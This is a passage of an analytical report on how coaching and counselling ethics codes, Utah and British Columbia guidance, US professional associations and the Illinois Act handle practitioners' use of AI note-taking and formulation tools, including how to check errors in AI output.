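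The standard applies a coach's existing duties to her use of tools but doesn't add a specific duty to check what the tools produce. A coach would have to infer that duty from the rest of the code. Standard 4.3, for example, is about staying alert to signs that the client no longer benefits from the coaching. On a reasonable reading, this would cover a client whose sessions have drifted towards the software's themes.

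ICF's commentary on Standard 2.5 deals mainly with consent and confidentiality. It makes the coach responsible for obtaining informed consent, researching a tool's risks and planning for a breach of confidentiality before proposing the tool. The word "risks" could include false or missing content, but the commentary doesn't mention either. Its suggested questions about coaching platforms cover contracts, roles and data handling, but not accuracy.

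In its commentary on Standard 2.6, ICF also emphasizes confidentiality. It counts speech-to-text companies among a coach's support personnel, whose conduct the coach is responsible for, and recommends a signed agreement in which they accept the ethical standards on confidentiality. Following this advice would not ensure that a transcript is accurate.

Coaches may also learn a different version of the rule from their trainers. Erickson tells them that Standard 2.5 requires them to disclose their use of AI, although the word "AI" does not appear in the standard. The school also says that ICF recommends consent as good practice but does not require it, whereas ICF's commentary makes the coach responsible for obtaining it. Even the stricter version teaches coaches only what to tell clients about the tool, not how to handle its mistakes.

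### The guidelines for members

In September 2025, ICF issued more detailed advice on using AI, the *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Client Protection Guidelines*, which only members can read. ICF's public *Exclusive Resource* advertises "clear do’s, don’ts, and best practices" but doesn't list them. The fullest public account of the guidelines is on the page about Reid's platform, which compares the product with them point by point. ICF has not endorsed the platform, and a developer has an obvious interest in showing that his product complies.

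According to this second-hand account, the ICF accepts AI for preparing sessions, professional development and pattern analysis. It rejects clinical diagnoses by AI, undisclosed use of AI, AI that communicates with clients, and the replacement of human judgement. Coaches must review and validate AI-generated content before using it with clients, and they remain responsible for all decisions.

If the account is right, this is the clearest instruction about errors in any of ICF's texts on AI, but it is a small part of the guidelines. Of the 16 entries in the developer's comparison, six concern where client data goes and how coaches protect it, and two concern telling people that AI was involved. Only the entry on quality assurance is mainly about checking output, though the entries on inappropriate use and liability also involve judgement. These counts are only a rough guide because the developer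 may have grouped the original points differently.

Reid, in *ICF AI Guidelines and Client Protection*, likewise thinks ICF's strongest recommendation is its advice on where client data goes. ICF prefers "sequestered" models, which keep the data within the coach's own environment. Reid has a commercial reason to stress this point, since his platform can run on the coach's own computer. Running a model locally protects confidentiality but does not necessarily make the model more accurate. If it is smaller than the models that large companies run, it may well write worse summaries.

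The comparison also shows how easily a product can meet the quality assurance requirement. The developer says the platform meets it because the coach can check every score against the transcript, but that doesn't mean she will. The platform's permanent log lists the session, model and time of each analysis. As described, it doesn't record whether the coach listened to the passage or changed the score. A record of her corrections would be better evidence of review.

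Checking against the transcript isn't always enough, either. For a theme or a goal, the coach also needs to ask the client. The engineer had talked about delegation for most of the hour, so his coach could have read the whole transcript and still accepted the goal, although it was not what the engineer most wanted to work on.

It is also unclear where pattern analysis ends and replacing human judgement begins. A coach who reads a suggested theme, finds it plausible and decides to ask about it hasn't obviously handed her judgement to the software. But if she asks about the suggested theme every time, the software effectively determines the agenda. She could check this by counting how many of her last ten sessions opened with a topic that came from the client.

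Disclosure rules could also help with accuracy. If the coach says, "The software picked out delegation as a theme. Does that fit?", the engineer may find it easier to disagree than if the coach had offered the theme as a personal opinion. A general clause about AI in the coaching agreement would not give him that opportunity. Nobody seems to have tested how coaching clients respond to such a question, and some may trust the computer more than the coach.

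ICF's publicly available *Coaching + AI* takes a positive view of the tools. The uses it lists include organising notes, tracking goals over time and bringing out themes "for further exploration", and it advises coaches to consider whether the technology serves the client. The words "for further exploration" leave room for the client to disagree.

Clients and sponsors cannot read the stricter guidelines for themselves, so an employer cannot look up whether a coach should have checked the themes in a report. ICF does recommend that coaches give everyone involved a link to the full code of ethics and point out the parts that concern them.

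### Other coaching bodies

Coaches can also belong to the European Mentoring and Coaching Council (EMCC) or the Association for Coaching. These two bodies drew up *The Global Code of Ethics*, which applies to coaches, mentors and supervisors and has since gained other signatories. Its introduction describes a field that is becoming more professional, with support from digital technologies such as data science and AI. This description doesn't help coaches decide what to do with a doubtful summary.

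A coach has to follow the code of every professional body she belongs to, including BACP's if she is a member. If she belongs to none, she is accountable only to her clients and under the law and her contracts.

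## The BACP Ethical Framework of 2026

BACP, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, is the largest professional organisation in its field in the UK. Its members include coaches, supervisors and trainers, as well as services and training courses. UK law does not restrict who can call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist, so BACP's ethical code binds only those who choose to join. A member who breaks it may lose their registration.

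In August 2026 BACP published its *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026), which will replace the 2018 version and includes duties on the use of AI. Panels that hear complaints against members will use it as a reference point for the standards they expect. The framework gives its starting date as 1 November 2026, but BACP's FAQs on it give midday on 3 November, and BACP's *Impact Assessment on the Ethical Framework 2026* (2026) gives 4 November. Members work under the 2018 version until the new one takes effect, so no panel has yet applied the new wording, and nobody knows yet how strictly panels will interpret it.

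### Clause 2.1(e) and one counsellor

Clause 2.1(e) sets out the duties on AI. Members must assess the risk of any AI tool, digital tool or online platform before they use it. They must also "be able to demonstrate" that they are competent to use it, understand how it handles data, are honest with clients about it, have clients' informed consent, and have not let it make their decisions for them. A counsellor who did all this but kept no record of it may have little evidence to show a panel.

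In an invented example, a counsellor in private practice sees a teacher who panics whenever a colleague observes her lessons. In the second session, the client complains that her mother-in-law criticises the way she brings up her children. The AI tool that drafts the counsellor's session notes writes "mother" instead of "mother-in-law", and the counsellor signs the note without noticing. After the fourth session, the tool also proposes a formulation that the client grew up with a critical mother, learned that she lost affection when she made mistakes, and now dreads being watched.

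She should have assessed the tool before using it with any client. BACP doesn't prescribe how to do this. She could record two or three practice sessions with a colleague playing the client, compare each draft with the recording, and write down what the tool got wrong. A dated page of findings would be much better evidence than the vendor's brochure. Notes and formulations need separate assessments, because a formulation is harder to check. But the false histories at Alma appeared months after the launch, so a test in the first week would not have revealed them. The clause doesn't expressly require members to repeat the assessment after an update.

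A counsellor needs to be competent both in using the software and in formulating without it, because someone who has never worked out a formulation alone is poorly placed to judge one. A certificate from the vendor's training course would be evidence only of the first skill. Formulations she wrote for earlier clients would be more convincing. Members must also discuss in supervision whether they are competent to work with particular groups of clients, and a note of such a discussion would help show her competence.

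The duty to understand how a tool handles data mostly concerns confidentiality, but data handling also affects whether she can find a mistake later. If the vendor deletes the transcript when she signs the note, she can't check after the fourth session whose mother the client meant. While she holds the transcript, it is part of the client's record. BACP's *Ethical Framework 2026 Glossary of Terms* (2026) counts recordings and every kind of note as records, so a proposed formulation she rejected but never deleted probably counts too. She could show a panel the vendor's storage terms and the settings she chose.

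Members must be honest with clients about the benefits and risks of the tools they use. "I use software to help with my notes" would be true, but it would leave out that the software also suggests explanations for the teacher's panic. If the counsellor adds that the software sometimes mixes up people or facts, the teacher also knows that she can correct it. The written working agreement that members must give their clients could be evidence that the counsellor explained this.

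The counsellor must obtain informed consent before entering any personal data into an AI tool. BACP defines consent as freely given, informed and specific, so a client who agreed to AI-drafted notes has probably not agreed to an AI-generated formulation. A dated form with a separate box for each use would show a panel what the client accepted. Being able to point to clients who refused, and whose notes the counsellor wrote herself, would help even more by showing that clients had a real choice.

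### Deciding for herself

Under the last part of the clause, which matters most for a practitioner's judgement, members must be able to demonstrate that they "have not deferred or outsourced our decision-making to AI tools". They remain responsible for critically evaluating what a tool produces and for any decision they base on it.

In BACP's *Ethics and the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a teaching video from May, two people who worked on the framework discuss this duty. One of them, Richard, warns that when counsellors ask AI for formulations or for help with ethical dilemmas, its explanations may be eloquent and persuasive without being correct or right for the client. He also says that counsellors who use the tools routinely risk outsourcing the ethical reasoning and reflective practice that sharpen their empathy and skills.

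The formulation about the critical mother is persuasively worded. It sounds like insight because it links a childhood to a present fear in a way that therapists have often seen. Richard wants counsellors to act as an "ethical gate" that AI output must pass before it enters the counselling. This is sound advice, but doctors were meant to play the same role in the planted-error experiment, and they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

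Richard advises outsourcing administration and keeping the parts of the work that are "most precious". His examples are automated bookings and notifications. Session notes are harder to classify because they look like paperwork, but writing them is also part of reflective practice.

BACP also requires members to be able to give a rationale for their ethical decisions, and lists six questions the rationale must answer. It is debatable whether accepting a formulation counts as an ethical decision, but the questions suit it well. The table contains shortened versions of the questions and what the counsellor might have written.

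| Question | The counsellor's entry |
|---|---|
| What are the ethical issues? | The software has proposed a cause for the panic that the client has not suggested herself. |
| How will the person affected take part? | Describe it on Thursday as the software's idea and ask what fits and what doesn't. |
| Which factors within the work matter? | The client tends to agree with people in authority. Ask an open question about her family first. |
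| Which outside factors matter? | Her school has asked for a letter. Leave any explanation of the panic out of it for now. |
| What was the decision, and what came of it? | She said that her mother was never critical. Formulation dropped. |
| Who reviewed the process? | Discussed with supervisor on 14 May. Notes of all four sessions reread. |

This would be good evidence, especially if she had also written a few lines about the client before seeing the software's version. It isn't proof, since a chatbot could write all six entries in seconds. A panel that doubted the entries could ask her to explain the case in her own words.

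### False notes and apologies

Members must ensure that their records are factual, adequate and relevant. The signed note about a critical mother was not factual, and it makes no difference that software wrote the first draft. The counsellor should add a dated correction and look for the same mistake in the later notes. A formulation is an interpretation, so she can keep it in the record honestly if she labels it as a working idea and notes where it came from.

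Under clause 2.2, members must tell clients about "anything that has not gone to plan", explain promptly what happened and its likely effects, apologise, and act to limit harm. The counsellor would tell the teacher that a note had named the wrong person and that a suggested explanation was based on that mistake. If the school or a doctor had already received a letter based on the note, she would have to correct the letter too.

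The wording is very broad. A counsellor who deletes a wrong sentence before signing surely doesn't owe anyone an apology, but BACP sets no threshold for deciding whether an error that stayed in the notes for a month and affected nothing requires one. During the consultation on the draft framework, some participants worried about what should happen if something goes wrong more than once, as it probably will with an AI note tool. After a third apology, a client may reasonably ask why the counsellor still uses the tool.

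The duty to apologise also begins only when the practitioner finds the mistake. If the teacher had politely agreed that her mother could be difficult, the counsellor would not have known she had anything to apologise for.

### Supervision as a safeguard

BACP requires members to have regular supervision, independent of line management, in which they can reflect in depth on all aspects of their practice. This would include the software they use. A counsellor whose employer chose the software can therefore discuss its mistakes with someone who does not benefit if she finishes her notes faster.

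But the supervisor was not in the session and usually knows the client only from the counsellor's account. If the counsellor begins with "her mother was very critical", the supervisor also starts from the tool's mistake, and they may spend half an hour building on it. A supervisor can guard against this by asking the counsellor to describe the client before mentioning anything the software suggested, and then to say which of the client's words support those suggestions. The question "What did she tell you about her mother?" might well have exposed the error.

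A counsellor with twenty clients and ninety minutes of supervision a month has only four and a half minutes for each client, so in practice she will mostly discuss those who worry or puzzle her. A persuasive formulation from the software makes a client less puzzling, so she may not bring the cases in which it has misled her. She could set aside part of each meeting for a client chosen at random.

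Some counsellors put their supervision questions to a chatbot, according to BACP's *Artificial Intelligence and technology in therapy member survey report executive summary* (2025). This can't replace supervision under the framework, because members must confirm that their supervisor has the qualifications, experience and competence for the role. It is also a weak check on an AI formulation, because a chatbot given only what the counsellor typed will base its answer on the critical mother as readily as the first tool did.

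### Where the wording came from

BACP's published reports on its four-year review suggest some reasons why the clause took this form, though they don't explain it directly. Members had asked for a framework that was more concise and easier to understand. In the FAQs, BACP describes the new framework as interpretative and "not a set of rules", and says members can adapt it to different clients and workplaces if they can justify their decisions. Separate guidance is meant to supply the detail.

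Between October 2025 and January 2026, BACP discussed a draft of the framework with nine training courses, 23 services, four supervisors and a few others. BACP's *Analysis of second consultation data informing the Ethical Framework 2026* (2026) reports that participants wanted guidance that separates administrative from clinical uses of AI. They also asked whether practitioners can use AI to take notes and what "adequate" means in record-keeping. The clause does not settle any of these points, and the glossary explains "appropriate records" as ones that are adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary.

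BACP also surveyed its members on the draft, and 232 replied, a tiny share of the membership. BACP's *Practice-related resources member consultation informing the Ethical Framework 2026* (2026) lists AI among the topics on which respondents most wanted further guidance. Most found the draft clear, though some called it vague and others too long.

The demand that members "be able to demonstrate" their care may come partly from experience with complaints. Two chairs of conduct panels and a lawyer who presents cases to them took part in the discussions, and they focused on how the framework works as an accountability document. An AI risk and needs assessment may contain more of the reasoning. BACP's *Ethical Framework review analysis process of consultation data report* lists the assessment among the review's sources, but the assessment is not one of the 24 numbered reports listed in BACP's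 *Preparing for the 2026 Ethical Framework*.

### The shared charter and the matrix

UK counselling organisations have also worked together on AI through an expert reference group of professional bodies, awarding bodies, educators and independent practitioners, which first met on 30 January 2024. According to the *Shared AI Charter for Counselling & Psychotherapy* from the National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), the group was started by Kenneth Kelly and Rory Lees-Oakes, founders of the training company Counselling Tutor. NCPS, another professional body, was a founding member. Counselling Tutor's promotional *Ethical AI Practice Media Kit* names BACP among the participants.

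The group's one-page *2025 Shared AI Charter for UK Counselling and Psychotherapy Organisations* (2025) sets out five principles. One leaves the "therapeutic rationale", the reasoning behind the therapy, to trained counsellors in collaboration with clients. This comes closer to addressing formulation than anything in BACP's clause. It also gives the client a part in the reasoning, and the teacher was the person who could correct it in her case.

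The charter also calls for accuracy checks on "all AI generated data". The word "all" leaves less room for discretion than BACP's "critically evaluating", but the charter doesn't specify who should do the checking. Organisations rather than individual practitioners sign it, and it has no means of enforcement. CPCAB, which awards counselling qualifications, has adopted it, so it may still reach future counsellors through their training.

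Checking is hard even for people who think about AI professionally. The charter's fourth principle is "Equity and Accessibility", but Counselling Tutor's *Expert Reference Group on the use of AI in Counselling and Psychotherapy* lists it as "Quality and Accessibility". According to a note on the same page, ChatGPT helped with formatting and language, and the authors checked all the content. The different word may come from an earlier draft of the charter or from human error, but it is plausible enough that a checker could easily miss it.

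Kelly also wrote a practical checklist, *The AI & Therapy Critical Thinking Matrix*, informed by the group's discussions. The January 2026 version covers ten areas, and many of its questions are about the supplier. Kelly asks whether independent evaluations or published studies support the tool for its stated purpose, whether the marketing goes beyond the evidence, and who is responsible if a recommendation leads to harm. He also asks whether a tool that claims to diagnose or treat counts as a medical device under UK rules.

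One of Kelly's questions is whether a practitioner's use of a tool might drift from its stated purpose into something riskier, as when someone treats a wellbeing app as a diagnostic tool. This question would have been particularly useful to the teacher's counsellor, who had bought software to write notes and was now taking explanations from it. Evidence that the software writes good notes would not show that its formulations are sound.

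A completed matrix would be good evidence of a risk assessment under BACP's clause. Kelly also recommends revisiting it as tools change and discussing doubtful answers in supervision. But he sets no pass mark, so a counsellor could answer half the questions badly and still adopt the tool. Many of the questions suit apps that clients use themselves, and none covers how often a draft note contains an error.

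### How much checking is enough

BACP doesn't define how much checking counts as critical evaluation, or when using a suggestion becomes deferring to it. The counsellor would clearly be deferring if she pasted the software's formulation into her notes unread, and clearly not if she wrote her own, compared the two and asked the client. Many busy practitioners probably do something in between, reading the software's version, finding it convincing and keeping it. The clause doesn't settle whether that is acceptable.

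Some checks also sound more thorough than they are. If the counsellor reread her signed notes to see whether they supported the formulation, she would find the critical mother in the note from the second session, and she could truthfully tell a panel that she had checked the formulation against the record.

A counsellor's file might contain the same paragraph whichever way she had worked. A panel can assess only what it sees and hears, so it may judge a thoughtful counsellor with sparse records more harshly than a careless one with good templates.

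Deferral can also build up slowly. A counsellor who has accepted forty suggestions in a row may have stopped deciding for herself, although each acceptance looks reasonable on its own. She could count how many suggestions she changes or rejects, but a low number would be as ambiguous as the small number of edits at Talkspace.

### Practitioners and suppliers

Clause 2.1(e) puts every duty on the member, but a counsellor can't make a vendor publish its error rates or keep transcripts for longer. BACP's *MHRA Consultation* (2026), its reply to the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, argued that developers should also bear responsibility, by being liable for their technology and by giving services enough information and training to use it well.

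In the same reply, BACP warned that practitioners can't tell when an AI care plan is wrong if they can't see the reasoning behind it. This is in tension with a duty to evaluate AI output critically. A counsellor facing a complaint could quote the warning in her defence.

The two positions are compatible if the clause also means that a member who can't evaluate a suggestion shouldn't act on it. The counsellor can find out whether the teacher's mother was critical by asking, without knowing the software's reasoning. If the tool gave the teacher a 70% chance of dropping out without explaining the figure, the counsellor couldn't check it and shouldn't base a decision on it. The transparency that BACP wants from developers would help with some suggestions, but explanations of wrong advice did little to protect clinicians in the experiments that tested them.

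BACP can discipline its members but has no authority over software companies, which is a practical reason to place the duties on members. Accredited services also come under the framework, so a complaint about a tool that an employer imposed may concern the service as well as the counsellor. The counsellor could also list the employer's requirements among the outside factors in her rationale. Members who responded to BACP's survey in 2024 recommended more regulation and monitoring of the companies that make AI tools. NCPS has also asked for regulation that clearly distinguishes levels of risk for different applications.

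### A principle or a rule

BACP could instead have written a detailed rule, such as requiring members to compare every AI note with the transcript. Many could not follow it, because some vendors delete the transcript and some practitioners dictate or type their account, which leaves no transcript of the session. Members who do have a transcript could follow the rule without much thought, as practitioners can with Talkspace's rule that they edit every draft. The rule would also help little with formulations, because checking each sentence against a transcript can't establish why someone panics.

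Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. BACP's previous framework dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and a rule written for the software used then would have been little use to a counsellor with an AI note tool. The duty not to outsource decisions will still apply when the tools have changed. It also sets no minimum that members could use as an excuse. If BACP required them to read each draft once, some would do only that, and after a harmful error they could say they had complied.

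With a principle, members may learn what it requires only when a panel applies it after a client has complained. This is hardest on new practitioners. Trainers and supervisors told BACP that many go straight into private practice and can feel lost when an ethical problem comes up. Worked examples would probably help them more than a stricter clause. Consultation participants suggested pairs of cases that look similar but lead to different decisions. One pair could show a counsellor using an AI formulation acceptably and another deferring to it. BACP has promised further guidance for November 2026.

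A principle works better for formulations than for draft notes, because a note makes factual claims that someone can check while the evidence exists. BACP could reasonably add firm expectations that members read the draft note on the day of the session and that they choose tools that keep any transcript until they have checked the note.

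## Guidance and law in the United States and Canada

Utah's guidance is more specific than BACP's about when a therapist should check what an AI tool has written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's April 2025 guidance letter, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists*, asks therapists to review all AI-generated text about a patient before it enters the health record, before they share it with another provider, and before they base a diagnosis or treatment decision on it. The last check covers a therapist who asks a chatbot for a formulation and acts on it without filing it.

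The letter by Alice Schwarze and Zachary Boyd lists seven ways AI goes wrong. At least two depend on how the therapist uses the tool. She may give it material it wasn't built for, such as a patient's whole record when the software was designed to summarise therapy sessions. The result may look like a proper summary but lack critical information. She may also make a mistake in her request. If she asks about a patient's relationship with their sister when the patient has no siblings, the tool may invent a sister. A therapist with twenty-five clients could easily make this mistake by mixing up two of them.

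When a tool summarises a whole record, it may also give long entries more weight than short ones. A single line such as "mentioned an assault, return to this next week" could count for less than a page about a dispute at work.

### Overconfidence, over-reliance and the courts

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy distinguishes overconfidence from over-reliance. An overconfident therapist doesn't review the output, or accepts it even when she notices it conflicts with her own view. An over-reliant therapist can no longer do the task without the tool. One can lead to the other. A therapist with a transcript may stop taking notes and going back over the session in her mind, a habit that Schwarze and Boyd consider necessary for finding errors in the transcript.

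They also want therapists to know how often a tool produces inaccurate output and in what circumstances. Few therapists could meet this standard for counselling notes, because most published error rates come from general medicine. According to the letter, how often a therapist monitors a tool should depend partly on her familiarity with it. Familiarity is a doubtful reason to check less, because people become less watchful after long use of a tool that rarely fails.

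Schwarze and Boyd warn that courts may assume a transcript or record is accurate and admit it as evidence. They write that, in an extreme case, a fabricated detail could help convict a patient of a crime. They therefore recommend an authorship note stating that AI contributed to the text, so that a later reader who finds a strange sentence knows that software may have invented it. Such a note would have helped a colleague who inherited one of Alma's false histories. But a standard line at the foot of every record doesn't show which sentences came from the software, and readers may soon stop noticing it.

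Under the letter's rules, therapists should obtain consent before a tool records or transcribes sessions. If a tool only writes text for the record or suggests a treatment plan, without recording anything, they need only disclose its use. But a suggested plan can change a patient's therapy far more than a recording does.

The letter sets no penalties, and most of its advice is phrased as what therapists "should" do. A licensing board could still consult it when deciding what a careful therapist would have done. A Kansas board has posted a copy on its website, so therapists outside Utah may also see it.

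### Completeness in British Columbia

BCACC makes counsellors responsible for reviewing notes and transcripts for "accuracy and completeness". Checking for completeness includes looking for omissions, the most common error in most tests of AI notes. Counsellors must also apply their clinical judgement to every recommendation the software makes.

The guide rates tools that help develop treatment plans as higher impact than tools that help write notes, though both need human oversight before their output is final. This ranking is better than one based on whether the tools record, but the two uses are hard to separate because a false history in a note can become the reason for a later treatment goal.

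In one of the guide's examples, notes for a client from New Zealand are noticeably less accurate than those for other clients, even though the vendor trained the tool on New Zealand accents. The counsellor should know how to report the problem and how the vendor will deal with it. To notice such a difference, she would have to keep some record of her corrections for each client. BCACC also asks for a plan for tool failures, including incorrect output, with a way to return to working without AI.

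BCACC says clients in British Columbia should be able to refuse AI without losing access to the counsellor's services. The Utah letter allows a therapist who can't or won't work without a tool to help the patient find another therapist. BCACC's position also helps counsellors maintain their judgement, because those with a few clients who refuse AI keep practising writing notes themselves.

The guide's routine for maintaining a tool focuses less on accuracy. It ends with nine questions for regular review, mostly about legal compliance, security, updates and consent. Only one mentions erroneous output, and since it covers only unreported errors the counsellor knows of, she can answer no even if the tool has made errors she hasn't noticed.

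In its March 2025 guide, BCACC tells counsellors to treat the law as a minimum and follow their ethical code where the code requires more. Canada's Parliament had not passed the AI bill introduced in 2022 when the guide appeared, and the main law the guide names is the federal privacy statute. BCACC's code of ethics applies to all of its members' work and requires them to limit the consequences of harmful or incompetent activities.

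### American professional associations

In June 2025, the American Psychological Association published *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025), which connects the use of AI with psychologists' duties to put patients' safety first, protect privacy, promote equity and stay competent. In *APA Ethical Guidance for AI in Professional Practice*, Talbot (2025) says the guidance calls for validated tools and human oversight, with AI supporting professional judgement. His article, published on the website of the technology vendor Videra Health, stresses that the guidance does not restrict innovation.

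In *Applying APA's Ethical Guidance for AI Use*, Gleason describes the guidance as a useful starting point, particularly for psychologists who work alone, but raises further concerns for those in health care organisations. One difference is that a solo psychologist can stop using a poor tool immediately, whereas a therapist at a company like Kaiser may have to persuade a manager first.

The American Psychological Association's *Companion Checklist* (October 2024) gives psychologists a preliminary set of questions for choosing a tool. The association endorses no product and accepts no responsibility for the outcome, so psychologists have to judge the answers themselves.

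A 2026 work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association, advises therapists to reason independently before consulting AI, then verify its output, and to review notes before adding them to a record. The work group's report is not association policy or a practice guideline.

The American Counseling Association addresses its recommendations largely to clients. It says they should ask their counsellor about a tool's limits and how the counsellor ensures it is accurate. The association advises against using AI for diagnosis "at this point", but it expects counsellors to critically evaluate any AI-assisted diagnosis, so it evidently assumes that some will do so anyway. The licensed professional remains responsible for decisions, and clients should know who that is. The recommendations don't cover draft notes, although a wrong diagnosis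 can easily start in one.

Family therapists have a newer code, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires consent for recording and for care provided through technology, but doesn't explicitly cover tools that write documentation, as Ezra Lockhart points out in Family Therapy Magazine's *When the Chart Is Watching Back*.

### The Illinois Act

Illinois has turned some of these expectations into law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025, the day Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it. It mainly targets software that offers therapy in place of a licensed person. The state also wanted to protect the jobs of qualified providers, according to the announcement quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). These aims may explain why the Act does not contain the word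 "accuracy".

Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as appointments, billing and general messages that contain no therapeutic advice. They may also use it for supplementary support. The Act's examples are preparing and maintaining client records (including therapy notes), analysing anonymised data to track progress or identify trends, and finding outside resources or referrals. Other tasks can also count as supplementary support if they involve no therapeutic communication. In every case the therapist must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use".

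If a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed, she must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must consent in writing, which can be electronic, and can withdraw that consent later. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count as consent.

A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them.

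The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and circumstances. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so the maximum for a therapist who records 25 sessions without consent could be $10,000 or $250,000.

The rules for licensed professionals cover psychologists, social workers, counsellors and family therapists, but not physicians, including psychiatrists. Coaches have no specific exemption, and their legal position depends on the services they offer. Helping a manager delegate is probably not therapy, but a coach who advertises help with anxiety may be offering therapy without a licence, whether or not she uses AI.

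### A note, a theme and a treatment plan

The table applies the Act to three uses by a licensed therapist.

| Use | Written consent | What the therapist must do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft note | Required if the session is recorded or transcribed | Take full responsibility for the output |
| Theme across sessions | Same | Take full responsibility and review the analysis |
| Suggested treatment plan | Same | Take full responsibility, then review and approve the plan |

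The draft note is the clearest case, since the Act names therapy notes as a permitted use but expressly requires review only for trends and treatment plans. A therapist who signed a draft unread would be responsible for it. The Act doesn't plainly state a duty to read the draft, though the department might decide that "full responsibility" includes one.

The ban on detecting emotions could also affect ordinary notes. If a client says she has been miserable since March, the software can record that she said so. If it writes "client appeared anxious" because she hesitated, it has arguably detected an emotion. A psychologist in Illinois could have had this problem with a draft like the Dubai psychiatrist's, which described a patient as "euphoric". Correcting the word might not be enough, because the ban, unlike the rule on treatment plans, makes no exception for output that a therapist has reviewed.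 A therapist could avoid the problem by filling in the mood and affect headings herself. That would probably make the notes more accurate too, since she saw the client's face.

Finding a theme across a client's sessions may not fit the Act's example, which refers to anonymised data. Software can remove the client's name from twelve transcripts, but the therapist who reads the result still knows whose they are. The Act doesn't define "anonymized", and its list gives only examples, so analysis for one identifiable client might still qualify. The kind of theme also matters. Software that reports "he mentioned his brother in four sessions" is recording what a client said, whereas software that reports "his hopelessness is increasing" comes close to detecting a mental state.

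This puts Illinois at odds with other guidance. BCACC gives software that detects emotional tone as an example of how counsellors might use AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes both the benefits and the dangers of tools that label a patient's mood or estimate the risk of self-harm. The Illinois ban may prevent many unsupported inferences. It has little downside while vendors can't show how well their tools detect emotions in real sessions, but as written it would also exclude a tool that did this accurately.

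The therapist's approval is the main legal safeguard for a suggested treatment plan, but the Act doesn't define review or require her to record her reasons. This safeguard may achieve little. A therapist in Illinois could read a plan based on the mistake in the BACP example of the teacher with the supposedly critical mother, find it convincing and approve it, and she would seem to have complied.

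### When a reviewed note is still wrong

Suppose an Illinois social worker has her client's written consent to use an AI note tool. She reads the draft at the end of a long day, doesn't notice that the tool added a false history of abuse, and signs the note. The client discovers the error two years later.

The department could investigate, but it might find no violation. She used AI for a permitted purpose, obtained consent and reviewed the draft, and an honest mistake is not obviously a breach of the Act. An investigator could easily check the consent form, but the law doesn't require anyone to keep evidence of how carefully she read the note. The Act also doesn't require her to correct the note, tell the client or compensate him, though other laws and her professional code may require some of this.

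The client could sue for negligence. He would normally have to show that she had been careless and that the false line had harmed him, and he might have to do so without a transcript. If the court assumed that the signed record was accurate, as Schwarze and Boyd fear, he would first have to overcome that assumption. An authorship note might help him, but the Act only requires therapists to tell clients about the AI, not later readers of the record.

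The Act is harder to apply to the company that made the tool. Illinois can fine any "individual, corporation, or entity" that breaks the law, but a firm that sells note software to therapists is not offering therapy to the public. The client might have a claim against the company under other laws. *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, from the association of North American psychology licensing boards (ASPPB), quotes a speaker as saying that some states make the practitioner ultimately responsible and protect the platform.

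Vendors also leave the last check to the practitioner. In the American Psychiatric Association's *APA MentalHealthIT Suki Inquiry* (2025), the company Suki describes its routine audits but encourages users to review and edit notes for accuracy. PMHScribe, which makes a tool for psychiatry, calls human oversight "essential" in the association's *APA MentalHealthIT PMHScribe Inquiry* (2025). Its staff also review users' error reports daily, which could help with the errors that users notice. The association published Suki's answers without investigating the product's quality.

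Making practitioners responsible is reasonable because they attended the session, they hold a licence that a board can take away, and clients can find them. But only the software's developers can fix it, and they have less to lose from a false note.

Guidance without legal force can cover parts of the work that the law leaves out. The Utah letter covers text that never enters the record, and BCACC asks for completeness, which the Illinois Act doesn't mention. Schwarze and Boyd also advise therapists to confirm with patients what an intake chatbot has collected, but neither their letter nor the Illinois Act extends this check to session notes.

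### Is human review a formality?

A legal duty to review AI summaries may change little if people just click "approve". Lockhart describes a therapist who finishes an online session and finds an AI summary already in the record. The platform asks her to review, edit, approve and rate it, but she gets no extra time or pay. In an experiment, doctors who reviewed drafts still missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. On this view, most errors remain even though the law reassures clients and makes someone responsible for them.

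AI may save less time than careful checking takes. Lockhart cites a randomised trial with 238 doctors in which one AI scribe reduced note-writing time by about 9.5% and another made no significant difference. For a note that takes 15 minutes, a 9.5% reduction saves less than a minute and a half.

Even specialists miss mistakes when they review documents prepared with AI. Schwarze and Boyd used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to prepare the Utah letter, and state that they reviewed or revised all the AI-generated content. But their list of records that are hard to summarise contrasts entries written "with AI assistance" with entries written "with assistance from AI tools". One "with" should presumably be "without". A person may have made the mistake, but either way they didn't catch it in their review.

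These are good reasons not to rely on review alone, but they don't justify dropping it. A reviewer who catches one error in three still keeps many false statements out of clients' records, and she is most likely to catch the obvious ones. Being personally responsible also gives her a reason to refuse a poor tool, if her employer lets her.

Practitioners review an AI summary better when they have their own account of the session. Lockhart compared an AI summary of one of his sessions with his own note. The summary recorded that the patient "denied current safety concerns". His note described past abuse, her responsibilities as a parent and her repeated testing of boundaries, all of which he considered relevant to risk. It also included her remark that her previous therapist "broke up with me after 13 years", which the summary left out. This is one case, and Lockhart was judging his own note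 against the software's, but he could see what was missing because he had not based his note on the summary.

Few therapists will write two notes for every session. Even a few lines of their own take time, and employed therapists often don't control how their time is spent. The Illinois Act doesn't require employers to set aside paid time for checking AI notes. A law could require this, and inspectors could verify it from work schedules much more easily than they could judge how closely a therapist had read the notes.
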